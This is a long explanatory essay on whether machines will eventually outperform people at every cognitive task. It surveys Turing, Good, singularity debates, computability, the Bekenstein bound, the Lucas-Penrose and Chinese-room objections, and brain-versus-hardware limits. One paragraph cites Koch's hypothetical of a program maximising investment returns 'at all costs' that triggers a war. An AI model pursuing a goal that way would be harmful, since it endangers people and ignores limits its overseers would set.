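# Will machines outperform people at all cognitive tasks in the long run? The case and the strongest objections

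## The claim and the argument for it

Machine dominance of cognitive work is the hypothesis that machines will eventually do virtually every mental task better, faster or more cheaply than the best people can. The idea dates from the first years of digital computing. Its defenders usually start from the human brain, a physical object that evolution produced under tight limits on energy and size. They point out that nothing known in physics or mathematics implies that only brains can think. It is less clear whether this is enough to establish the hypothesis, and much of the disagreement arises because people use the same name for different claims.

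### What the words mean

A cognitive task is one whose result depends on processing information, such as proving a theorem, planning a campaign, diagnosing an illness or persuading a voter. The claim excludes tasks that depend on physical strength or dexterity. Most jobs include both kinds of task, so the claim applies to parts of jobs. For a surgeon, choosing an operation is a cognitive task, while stitching depends mostly on dexterity. The mathematician Alan Turing drew much the same line in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed that an interrogator question a person and a machine in writing, so that appearance and physical ability would not affect the result.

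Dominating cognitive tasks means doing virtually all of them better, faster or more cheaply than the best people or groups of people. Being faster or cheaper counts only if the result is at least as good, so a quick but wrong diagnosis would not qualify. The definition includes "virtually" because people already do a few tasks perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses, and a machine can at best match their quality.

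"Better than people" is vague unless we specify which people and what equipment they have. One possible bar is the best individual at each task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher one. Its superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no machine would ever count as better than people. The report also describes a "human obsolescence" test, which a system passes if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Genewein and colleagues prefer the comparison with experts, partly because the word "obsolescence" is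 misleading. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to put the machine to work on things that people find worthwhile.

The standard for dominance is the expert group, which may use ordinary tools but no advanced AI of its own. This is well above artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. It is close to what most writers mean by superintelligence, a system well beyond human experts, or on stricter definitions beyond large groups of them, on virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, because each excels in only one field. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current systems already are, so machines would overtake people on some tasks before others.

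"The long run" means however long technology keeps developing, provided that civilisation survives and does not stop it. Because the claim has no deadline, nothing that happens in the next ten years could refute it outright, so it has to rest more on the reasoning behind it than a dated prediction would.

### Turing and Good

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about whether a digital computer could pass for a person under written questioning. He asked whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of 1950 would. On his last page he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". This is weaker than the claim that machines will outperform people, because he expressed a hope rather than a prediction, and machines could compete without winning. He told his readers that he had no very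 convincing positive arguments and had therefore taken pains over the fallacies in contrary views. His dated forecast was modest. He thought that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for around a billion binary digits would imitate a person well enough that an average interrogator would identify it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes.

The statistician I. J. Good went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*). Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. He thought it more likely than not that the first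 ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century.

It did not happen by the date he predicted, which is evidence against his timing, though it does not affect his definition. But the passage combines the idea of a machine that outperforms everyone with the idea of a self-reinforcing process, and the two have been hard to separate since.

### Four claims that it is not

The self-feeding process is usually called the singularity. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) breaks that idea into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The claim that machines will outperform people at all cognitive tasks requires only superintelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years but argued that runaway growth is improbable.

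He defines a singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He begins with two quibbles about the mathematics. Exponential growth such as 2^t stays finite at every date, unlike the function 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1. And growth that is exponential on one scale of intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale, so whether it counts as "runaway" depends partly on the scale used.

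Walsh gives six arguments. First, speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent, and a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Second, the human level is not obviously a tipping point. Third, being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own skill at it. The deep learning of Walsh's day had become much better at recognising speech, but people still had to improve the learning algorithms. Fourth, returns may diminish. If a system starts at level 1, gains a half in its first redesign, and then gains half as much each time as the time before, its level rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 but never passes 2. Fifth, intelligence may have limits, as speed does in physics. Sixth, even exponential improvement cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still.

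*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls these arguments far from conclusive, and responds to the dog example by suggesting that an AGI might form better mental representations as well as think faster. Roman Yampolskiy, in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), goes through all six arguments and reaches similar conclusions, but leans more towards a singularity happening. The dispute continues. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) replied that experts disagree, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

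People in either camp can accept dominance, because superhuman machines might arrive slowly. Walsh says we might have to program much of this painfully ourselves. But limits on intelligence and intractable problems would hold back a slowly built machine as much as a runaway one, so the two questions are not fully separate. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are at or near a limit on intelligence, and equally little reason to think that the limit must be far above them. If it were only just above them, machines could still outperform people on speed and cost, but the claim would be much less interesting.

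The claim also has no deadline. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) lists forecasts for AGI that range from 2026 (Elon Musk) to "maybe 10 or 100 years from now" (the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus). Walsh himself thinks AI will match and likely exceed human intelligence within our children's lifetime. The long-run claim could still be true if all these dates were a century too early.

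The claim also doesn't imply that the machines will be conscious, because it concerns only their results. Turing found performance confused with consciousness in a lecture by Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but denied that anyone had to solve it before answering his question. Consciousness would matter to results if only a being that feels could do certain tasks well. That would be an objection to the idea that computation is enough, and a serious one if anybody could name the tasks.

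Finally, the danger from machines depends on things other than whether they outperform people. Writing in *Scientific American* in 2015, in "Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?", the neuroscientist Christof Koch found no discernible principle that would prevent an AI more intelligent than any person alive, but he argued that the danger lies in a machine's ultimate goals. He suggested that a narrow program built to maximise investment returns at all costs could trigger a war without being especially clever. Walsh attributes the risk to power, and uses chess as an example of machines winning without doing harm. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess computers coached amateurs and opened up new lines of play. One board game is weak evidence about a whole economy, but it does show that people can be outperformed without being harmed.

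### The argument in five premises

AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, sets out the case for the claim in ten steps. Human-level intelligence is physically possible, because human brains have it (1). We know of no reason to think that brains are near the limits of possible intelligence (2), and artificial minds appear to have some built-in advantages (3), so superhuman AI is very likely physically possible (4). That strongly suggests that people could create it (5). Present AI systems have abilities qualitatively like ours (6), which supports the same conclusion (7). Superhuman AI would be very valuable (8), so people would have large incentives to create it (9), and someone probably will (10).

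No single brain can do everything that brains can do. If each brain has room for the knowledge of only one career, a machine fit for every career might need far more storage than a brain and cost more to run. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its proof that such a range of abilities is possible, and counts only the labour of the person who does each task as its cost.

Its conclusion is also weaker than dominance. AI Impacts uses "superhuman" to mean a set of systems that together match people on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them on some. The argument needs a separate premise about how much room for improvement there is across tasks to get from "some" to "most". It also needs the assumption, unstated in the ten steps, that a computer can do whatever brains do. With these added and the interim conclusions (steps 4 and 7) folded in, the case has five premises.

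1. **The brain does nothing that a computer cannot do.** Brains show that some lump of matter can think, and this premise extends the point to computers. It usually rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
2. **Brains are far from physical limits.** This covers part of step 2 and all of step 3. The relevant limits include the speed of signals, the size of the device and the Landauer limit, which is the least energy that must escape as heat when a computer erases one bit of information at a given temperature.
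3. **Better performance than ours is possible on most tasks.** Step 2 treats this together with the previous premise, but room for better hardware does not guarantee room for better results.
4. **People can find a design that works.** This condenses steps 5 to 7.
5. **People will build the machines and give them the work.** This condenses steps 8 to 10. AI Impacts calls the step about incentives relatively uncertain, since social or legal consequences could cancel the profit.

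If people never find a design for such machines, or find one and refuse to use it, the conclusion is false. The conclusion could survive the failure of the premise about computation, because even if brains use some process that no computer can simulate, engineers might learn to build machines that use it too.

### Possible, feasible, actual

A system is possible if no law of physics or mathematics rules it out, and the first three premises are meant to establish only that. It is feasible if people could build it on purpose with knowledge and resources they can obtain. It is actual only once somebody builds it. AI Impacts illustrates the gap between possible and feasible with the exact pattern of water at Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes, which occurred but which people may never be able to reproduce. For the gap between feasible and actual, the psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage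 that Walsh quotes, recalls the domed cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars of the future imagined in his childhood. There are no domed cities, though no law of nature forbids them.

The in-principle argument that machine dominance is possible is based on physics and mathematics. It doesn't depend on any trend in AI progress, so someone could have made it in 1950, and Turing's question about imaginable computers has this form. Step 6 of the longer version relies on what present systems can do, so it supports feasibility rather than possibility in principle.

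The trend argument extrapolates measurements of AI progress to the point where machines outperform people. These measurements include scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and the amount of computation that goes into AI systems, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They describe this kind of extrapolation as approaching superintelligence from below, with the risk that actual superintelligence looks very different from the projection. They also give a bound from above, Universal AI, which is a mathematically defined agent with the best possible average score across all computable tasks, where simpler tasks carry more weight. Computers can only approximate this agent, so it sets an upper limit on performance without showing how to approach that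 limit or how close real machines can get.

Different evidence would undermine each argument. Thirty years of stalled progress would defeat the trend argument but not the in-principle argument, though it would raise doubts about whether people can find a design. A discovery that brains do something uncomputable would refute the first premise of the in-principle argument, but benchmark scores could keep rising. Only the trend argument yields dates. Neither argument yields a probability that everyone would accept, because informed people disagree about which model to use and what numbers to put into it. This is called deep uncertainty.

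## Whether the brain does anything a computer cannot

If the brain does something beyond computation, computers might never match people at some tasks, however fast the hardware becomes. To judge whether it does, we need to know what computers can and cannot do. Mathematicians had worked out most of this before anyone built an electronic computer.

### What a computer can compute

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine with a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table lists the symbol to write, the direction in which to move and the next state. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the head moves right along the strokes, writes another in the first blank square and stops. With longer tables, a Turing machine can multiply, play chess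 or run any program that a modern computer runs, though much more slowly. The tape has no end, so the machine never runs out of memory.

Turing also showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. The table of any Turing machine is a finite list, so someone can write it on the tape as data, and a universal machine can read and follow it. This principle lets the same laptop run a spreadsheet and a chess program.

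A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the correct output for every input and then stops. Most functions are not computable. Each Turing machine has a finite table of rules, so all the machines can be listed in order, but there are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers to list this way. The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always decided this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will loop. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

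The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by following a finite set of exact instructions. Nobody can prove it, because "exact instructions" is an informal idea. The main evidence is that Alonzo Church, Turing and others defined computability in quite different ways and all arrived at the same set of functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that recent writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. The thesis is about what someone like a clerk could work out with pencil and paper, and it leaves open whether a brain works by following instructions at all.

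In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed a principle about physical systems rather than a clerk's calculations. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle states that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system that finite resources could produce. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the computer and the system apart. This standard suits the question of dominance well, since dominance concerns only results.

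Deutsch regarded his principle as a claim about the world, with the same standing as the conservation of energy. On his view, calculators work because the laws of physics permit devices that add. Different laws might have made addition uncomputable, or permitted a device that solves the halting problem. Experimenters could test such a device by running programs it had classified as never halting, and if even one halted, that would refute the theory behind the device. The device is logically possible, but Deutsch thought physics seems to rule it out.

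Classical physics does not satisfy the strict form of Deutsch's principle. A classical system has a continuous range of possible states, but there are only as many programs as whole numbers, so a Turing machine can approximate the system but not simulate it perfectly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of distinguishable states. This computer can do some tasks faster than an ordinary one, but it computes the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum one by multiplying matrices, though this takes an enormous amount of computation. So even if the brain relied on known quantum effects, it could not compute anything that an ordinary computer cannot.

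### The argument from physics

The case that a computer can do whatever a brain does has four steps.

1. The brain is a physical system of limited size, and it obeys the same laws as other matter.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate those laws to any precision we choose.
3. So a computer could take in the signals that reach a brain through its nerves and produce the signals that the brain would send out, or at least produce them with the same probabilities.
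4. A person's contribution to a cognitive task leaves the brain as signals of this kind, so the computer could do the task as well as the person.

Deutsch argued in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012) that artificial general intelligence must be possible, because some program can emulate, in as much detail as we like, anything that the laws of physics require objects to do. He also complained that the field had made no progress in six decades. Both statements can be true, because the argument doesn't identify the program or predict when someone will write it.

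Most of the dispute is about step 2. In 2009 a physicist commenting on a blog at The New Atlantis argued that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a sufficiently powerful computer can simulate it. The blogger replied that it is an open question whether physics is computable, because quantum mechanics may be indeterministic. He had also argued in his post that tiny errors in the simulated parts might add up to wildly different behaviour.

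Neither point seems decisive. A computer with a source of random numbers can produce each response with very nearly the probability that the brain would. Errors might well lead a simulated chess player to choose a different move from the original, but the original might also choose differently on another day. Brains are warm and noisy and still do good mental work, so their skill can hardly depend on details that the noise constantly wipes out. The simulation needs to match the person's ability, which it can do without having the same thoughts.

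An undiscovered physical law is harder to exclude. The general rules of quantum theory permit any change that keeps the total probability at one, and some of these changes would encode uncomputable functions. Computability therefore depends on which interactions nature contains, and Deutsch left the question open until physicists understand the universe better. His principle cannot settle it alone, because it generalises from systems that physicists have studied, and a brain proving a theorem is not one of them. The better support for step 2 is that physicists have tested the laws governing matter at the brain's temperature very thoroughly and have found no deviation that would support a sceptic's case.

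The argument also does not cover cost or who would write the program. Brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software, is one of several conceivable routes. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept materialism but dispute that people could ever design a suitable model.

### What the Bekenstein bound adds

Step 1 describes the brain as limited in size, and physicists have a way of putting a number on how much information such an object can hold. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit that depends on an object's size and energy. His reasoning involved black holes. If a box could hold more disorder than the limit allows, someone could lower it into a black hole and reduce the total entropy of the universe, against the second law of thermodynamics. In bits, the limit is

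I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E is its total energy including the energy of its mass, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. *Quantum information measures and their applications in quantum field theory* (2017) points out that Newton's gravitational constant does not appear in the formula, which suggests that the limit should hold even where gravity is absent.

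For an object at rest, E = mc², so the limit is about 2.58 × 10⁴³ bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. For a 1.5-kilogram brain in a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, this gives 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, so the figure writers usually quote is correct.

This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of what a brain stores. Storing that many bits in silicon, at one bit per atom, would take a cube about 37 kilometres across. In 1985 Deutsch used an even looser limit, based on the area of the enclosing surface. For the same sphere, it allows about 8 × 10⁶⁷ bits. The size of the number did not matter to him as long as it was finite.

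How secure the bound is depends on what we take it to limit. Standard quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for particles and forces, implies that a finite volume can hold an infinite amount of information. In *Qubit Field Theory*, Deutsch found that no known theory of this type obeys Bekenstein's bound, though he thought there was strong reason to believe the bound. Horacio Casini's *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008) gives a version that makes sense in quantum field theory, by subtracting the entropy and energy present even in empty space. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), Hayden and Wang describe the reading of the bound as a general limit on information as "folklore rather than established fact". They studied a sender who can use all of space and an accelerating receiver who can reach only part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the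 bound, but a weaker quantum resource called zero-bits did not, unless the sender was limited as well as the receiver. Since a person's answers to questions consist of ordinary bits, the exception probably matters little here, but the figure for the brain still comes from applying a conjecture.

If the brain has a finite number of distinguishable states, then any rule for getting from one state to the next amounts to a finite table of numbers, and some program contains that table to any accuracy we like. On this assumption, even unknown physics could not make the brain strictly uncomputable.

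This strong conclusion needs little argument, because every finite list of answers is computable. A program that gives the answers must therefore exist, but it might be no shorter than a table of them, and we might never be able to find it. A table with one answer for every string of 100 letters would have about 10¹⁴¹ entries, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a sceptic can accept the bound and still claim that the brain draws on something no program of manageable size could reproduce.

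### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The best-known attempt to prove that minds can do more than computers relies on Gödel's theorem, not on physics. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in books published in 1989 and 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out both versions and the replies to them.

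A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A machine that prints theorems of arithmetic amounts to a formal system, because it has a limited number of starting assumptions and types of operation, which someone could write down. Lucas's argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose a mathematician is a machine, so that some consistent formal system F captures all the arithmetic she can prove.
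2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any such system with enough arithmetic in it, a sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F does not prove it.
3. If F proved G(F), F could also check that proof, and would thereby prove that G(F) is false. A consistent system cannot do this. So F does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
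5. She can therefore do something that F cannot, so she is not F. The same reasoning works against any other system that anyone proposes, so she is not a machine.

Lucas argued that for each proposed machine there is one respect in which the mind does better, and that this is enough to show that the mind and the machine differ. He did not claim that minds are better than machines in general.

The trouble is in step 4. The mathematician has shown only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To go further than F, she has to know that F is consistent. She may have good grounds for thinking so if F is a small textbook system. But F is supposed to capture all her arithmetical reasoning, so she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if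 she is such a system, she cannot prove hers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared.

Lucas answered that people do contradict themselves, but by mistake rather than as a set policy, since they drop contradictions when they notice them. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine might assert anything, while people do not believe just anything. However, a contradiction could lie so deep in someone's beliefs that she never infers anything from it, and in some logics a contradiction does not imply everything. Lucas also pointed out that Gerhard Gentzen had proved the consistency of elementary number theory by using principles from outside it. But those principles need to be consistent too, and it is not clear how anyone could check all of her own reasoning without relying on some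 of it. Finally, Lucas suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all, but we might need that assumption and still be wrong about it.

One response is to add G(F) to F as an axiom, which gives the machine a new system that proves G(F) at once. Lucas replied, correctly, that the new system has its own Gödel sentence, and that this is true even if we add a rule that generates infinitely many such sentences. But the mathematician has to find each new Gödel sentence too. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand, in which case nobody could construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help. That seems to change the subject, because the contest is then between F and a group of people with computers, and the group might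 itself be a machine with a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.

Turing had replied to an objection of this kind in his 1950 paper. He wrote that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they should not be too pleased when a machine does, and that each such victory is over one particular machine, while others might be cleverer. The point about mistakes is probably more damaging to the objection. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves. It does not prevent a machine from guessing, checking, revising its answers and sometimes being wrong, which is roughly how mathematicians work. Such a machine could assert G(F) for the same reasons that the mathematician does.

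C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that a person may be unable to assert a true sentence without being any less intelligent for it. His example was "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, although everyone else can see that it is true, and nobody would conclude that Lucas is less intelligent.

*On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) presents general theorems which imply that the arithmetic Lucas attributes to people is inconsistent. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thought it clear that Gödel did not believe there were such problems. But Krajewski cites Gödel for the view that his incompleteness theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine.

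In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose presented a version that derives a contradiction from the mathematician's belief that she is a machine. Suppose she assumes that the formal system F captures her reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so she concludes that F is sound. Then F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must also be sound, so she knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, and given her assumption, F′ can prove whatever she can see to be true. So she both can and cannot see that the sentence is true, and Penrose concluded that no formal system captures her reasoning.

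The philosopher David Chalmers thought the argument's weakest point was the claim that a mathematician knows her own reasoning to be sound, and he tried to show that this claim leads to a contradiction on its own. The computer scientist Drew McDermott looked at how mathematicians actually behave. Even competent mathematicians sometimes reason unsoundly. Many accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only in 1890.

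Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes by their own standards, and that only the results they regard as "unassailably" true have to be sound. This helps if we can say in advance which results those are. McDermott thought the term far too vague, and the Kempe case suggests why. If "unassailable" means that experts feel certain, the set may contain errors. If it means that no error will ever turn up, nobody can know which results belong to the set. Either way, mathematicians lack the knowledge of their own soundness that the argument requires.

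Lucas's proof, if successful, would show that people beat each machine at asserting a sentence built specially for that machine. Machines could still be dominant, because dominance requires only that they do better on virtually all tasks. Penrose's conclusion is a greater threat to the claim of dominance, because he held that mathematical understanding in general is not computable, and an ability of that sort might be useful for almost any task.

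### Non-computable physics in the brain

If people can do something uncomputable, some physical process in their brains must be responsible. Penrose accepted this and proposed new physics to explain it, because known quantum physics would not be enough. A quantum computer computes no more functions than a Turing machine. When a quantum system passes from a mixture of possibilities to a single outcome, the standard theory treats the result as random. According to the encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, he suggested that the result instead depends on a non-computable influence in the fine structure of space and time. He located the relevant events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, including neurons.

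For the new physics to affect mathematics, it must be real, occur in microtubules, change which neurons fire, and do so in ways that help people find truths. Each of these is a substantial claim, and much of the motivation for all of them comes from the argument about Gödel. Chalmers and McDermott both concluded that readers unconvinced by that argument have little reason to accept the physics, though Penrose also appealed to Benjamin Libet's work on the timing of conscious experience. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* dismisses the Gödel argument as "a thoroughly dead horse" but treats whether the brain is a quantum computer as a completely distinct issue. The two are distinct in the sense that the brain could use quantum effects even if Lucas and Penrose were wrong about Gödel.

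The usual physical objection is decoherence. A quantum system can hold several possibilities together only while its surroundings do not disturb it, and the inside of a cell is warm, wet and crowded. In the 1990s Stanley Klein argued that the brain is too hot, and its proteins too floppy, for quantum effects to be easy to find in the activity that precedes a neuron's firing. He also noted that Penrose conceded that the firing is classical, and had never said what microtubules could do to the connections between neurons that ordinary chemistry could not. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the relevant quantum states would survive for between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons work on scales of a thousandth to a tenth of a second. Stuart Hameroff, who developed the microtubule proposal with Penrose, replied with two colleagues that the right figure for microtubules was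 as much as a ten-thousandth of a second, which is far longer than Tegmark's estimate but still shorter than the time a neuron takes to fire.

Some later experiments have kept the proposal under discussion. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College reported that rats took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they were first given a drug that binds to microtubules. This is some evidence that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but it does not show that quantum effects are involved, and an ordinary chemical explanation would fit the result equally well.

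Better evidence of quantum effects in the brain would not show that it does anything a computer cannot. If neurons used these effects in ways that known theory allows, a computer could still simulate the result, and a quantum computer might do so efficiently. Penrose needs evidence of a process that departs from quantum theory in a non-computable way, and no experiment on neurons has provided any. Deutsch wrote in his 2012 essay that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation do not find quantum explanations of the brain's special abilities plausible.

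Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition uncomputable, and that no such argument has gained the general acceptance of the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable. This condition may be too strict, since on Deutsch's view of computability the evidence could also come from physics. But there is no such evidence from physics either.

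### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could answer questions in Chinese without understanding them, so his objection does not depend on any limit on what computers can compute. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up the shapes and follows the rules to pass out other shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would understand none either, because it too only manipulates symbols by their shape.

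Many philosophers reply to Searle that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man inside does not. We needn't decide who is right to judge whether a machine could perform as well as a person, because Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect. His conclusion is about whether a system that answers this well understands Chinese.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify objections to machine consciousness by whether they concern the outputs a system can produce for given inputs, the procedure it uses, or the material it is made of. For example, two sorting programs can return the same ordered list by different methods, and someone might think the method matters to whether a system is conscious. The classification is also useful for objections about performance. The claim that people can do something uncomputable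 concerns outputs, so it directly challenges the view that machines can match people's performance, while Searle's argument doesn't dispute which outputs a machine can produce.

He also argued that people have always compared the mind to the latest technology, such as steam engines and telegraph systems, and that the computer is one more metaphor. Deutsch answered that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics, and nobody could have said that of a steam engine. This is a fair reply on whether a computer could do what the brain does, but it does not show that the brain is organised anything like a computer.

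A machine without understanding could still produce real mental work. A weather program simulates rain without getting anything wet, but Rapaport's counterexample, a program that composes music, really does write music, whether or not the music is any good. Similarly, other people can check and use a proof or a medical diagnosis without knowing what produced it. Someone could insist that a system without understanding would eventually give worse answers than a native speaker, perhaps at jokes or in conversations that the rulebook's writers had not foreseen. But that objection drops Searle's assumption that the answers are perfect and instead makes a prediction about performance, which people can test by asking the machine questions.

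## How far human brains are from physical limits

If human brains were already close to the limits of physics, machines could not do much better, even if they could do everything a brain does. People who expect machines to outperform us reply that evolution built brains under constraints that engineers do not share. This is easy to argue for speed, size and lifespan. It is harder to argue for energy, because the brain runs on only about 20 watts, and some researchers think computers waste too much power ever to overtake it.

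### Speed, size, memory and lifespan

Neurons communicate in short electrical pulses called spikes. Estimates of how often the fastest neurons fire range from a hundred to a thousand times a second, and most neurons fire far less often. A transistor, the tiny switch used to build computer chips, can change state billions of times a second. Spikes travel at up to 100 metres a second, while signals in a computer's wires move at roughly half the speed of light. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that computers are about a million times faster on both measures.

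Signal speed also affects how large a thinking machine can usefully be. A spike needs about a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. In the same time, a signal at half the speed of light covers 150 kilometres, so a machine the size of a city could pass signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. But if each clock cycle lasted a billionth of a second, the signal would cover only 15 centimetres per cycle, and designers would have to divide the work so that distant parts rarely wait for each other.

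The human brain's size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and an adult has to carry the brain and supply it with energy. A computer could fill a warehouse, and one 100 metres square and 10 metres high has about a hundred million times the brain's volume. Engineers would have to leave room between the chips for heat to escape, but they would still have far more space than a skull provides.

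Memory is harder to compare, since nobody is sure how brains store information. Cannell assumes the brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) that each store about 5 bits, for a total of about 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. The example supercomputer in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) has 400 terabytes. But *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) puts the brain's maximum capacity at 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, about 19,000 times that supercomputer's memory. Even if that estimate is right, a machine's owner can buy more memory for it, which isn't possible for a brain.

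By Cannell's rough count, a person who reaches their sixties has taken in perhaps 10 billion words. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about ten times as many. Most of what a person has learned disappears when they die. Computers wear out sooner than people do, but their owners can move the software to new machines.

### Why faster parts do not make a better mind

*How smart could a superintelligence get?* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses switching rates to estimate that a digital mind could think in a human way 10,000 times faster than a person. To leave a large safety margin, it assumes that reproducing the effect of one spike takes 1,000 transistor steps, one after another. A transistor that switches a billion times a second can complete that sequence 10,000 times before a neuron firing 100 times a second fires again. The estimate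 covers only how a spike passes along, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. The supplement acknowledges that scientists do not agree on how much computation that takes.

Real machines also lose much of the advantage. A brain uses all its synapses in parallel, and each one both stores a number and applies it, whereas a chip has to fetch its numbers from memory. Cannell estimated that a single 2021 graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. With a thousand such chips, an operator could run about a thousand copies at that pace, rather than one mind running a thousand times faster.

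Speeding up a mind also doesn't change its methods, which Walsh's example of the fast-thinking dog was meant to show. Extra speed improves a program's answers only if the program can use the extra steps to find better ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could do this. By Cannell's estimate, it matched champions at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years, but it examined at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a person does. It learned less from each position and made up for this by examining more of them.

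That worked because the rules of Go are exact, so an imagined game is as informative as a real one. A drug developer who thinks 10,000 times faster still has to wait to see whether the patients in a trial recover. Speed is also most valuable when a machine's work is already as good as a person's, since otherwise the machine may only produce bad work sooner.

### What software can do that brains cannot

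Computers can copy the numbers that make up a program to another machine without error. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, freedom to move between computers, exact copying, and rapid sharing of what a system has learned. Some of these are already covered by the hardware comparison, but copying, pausing and sharing are separate advantages, and brains have no equivalent.

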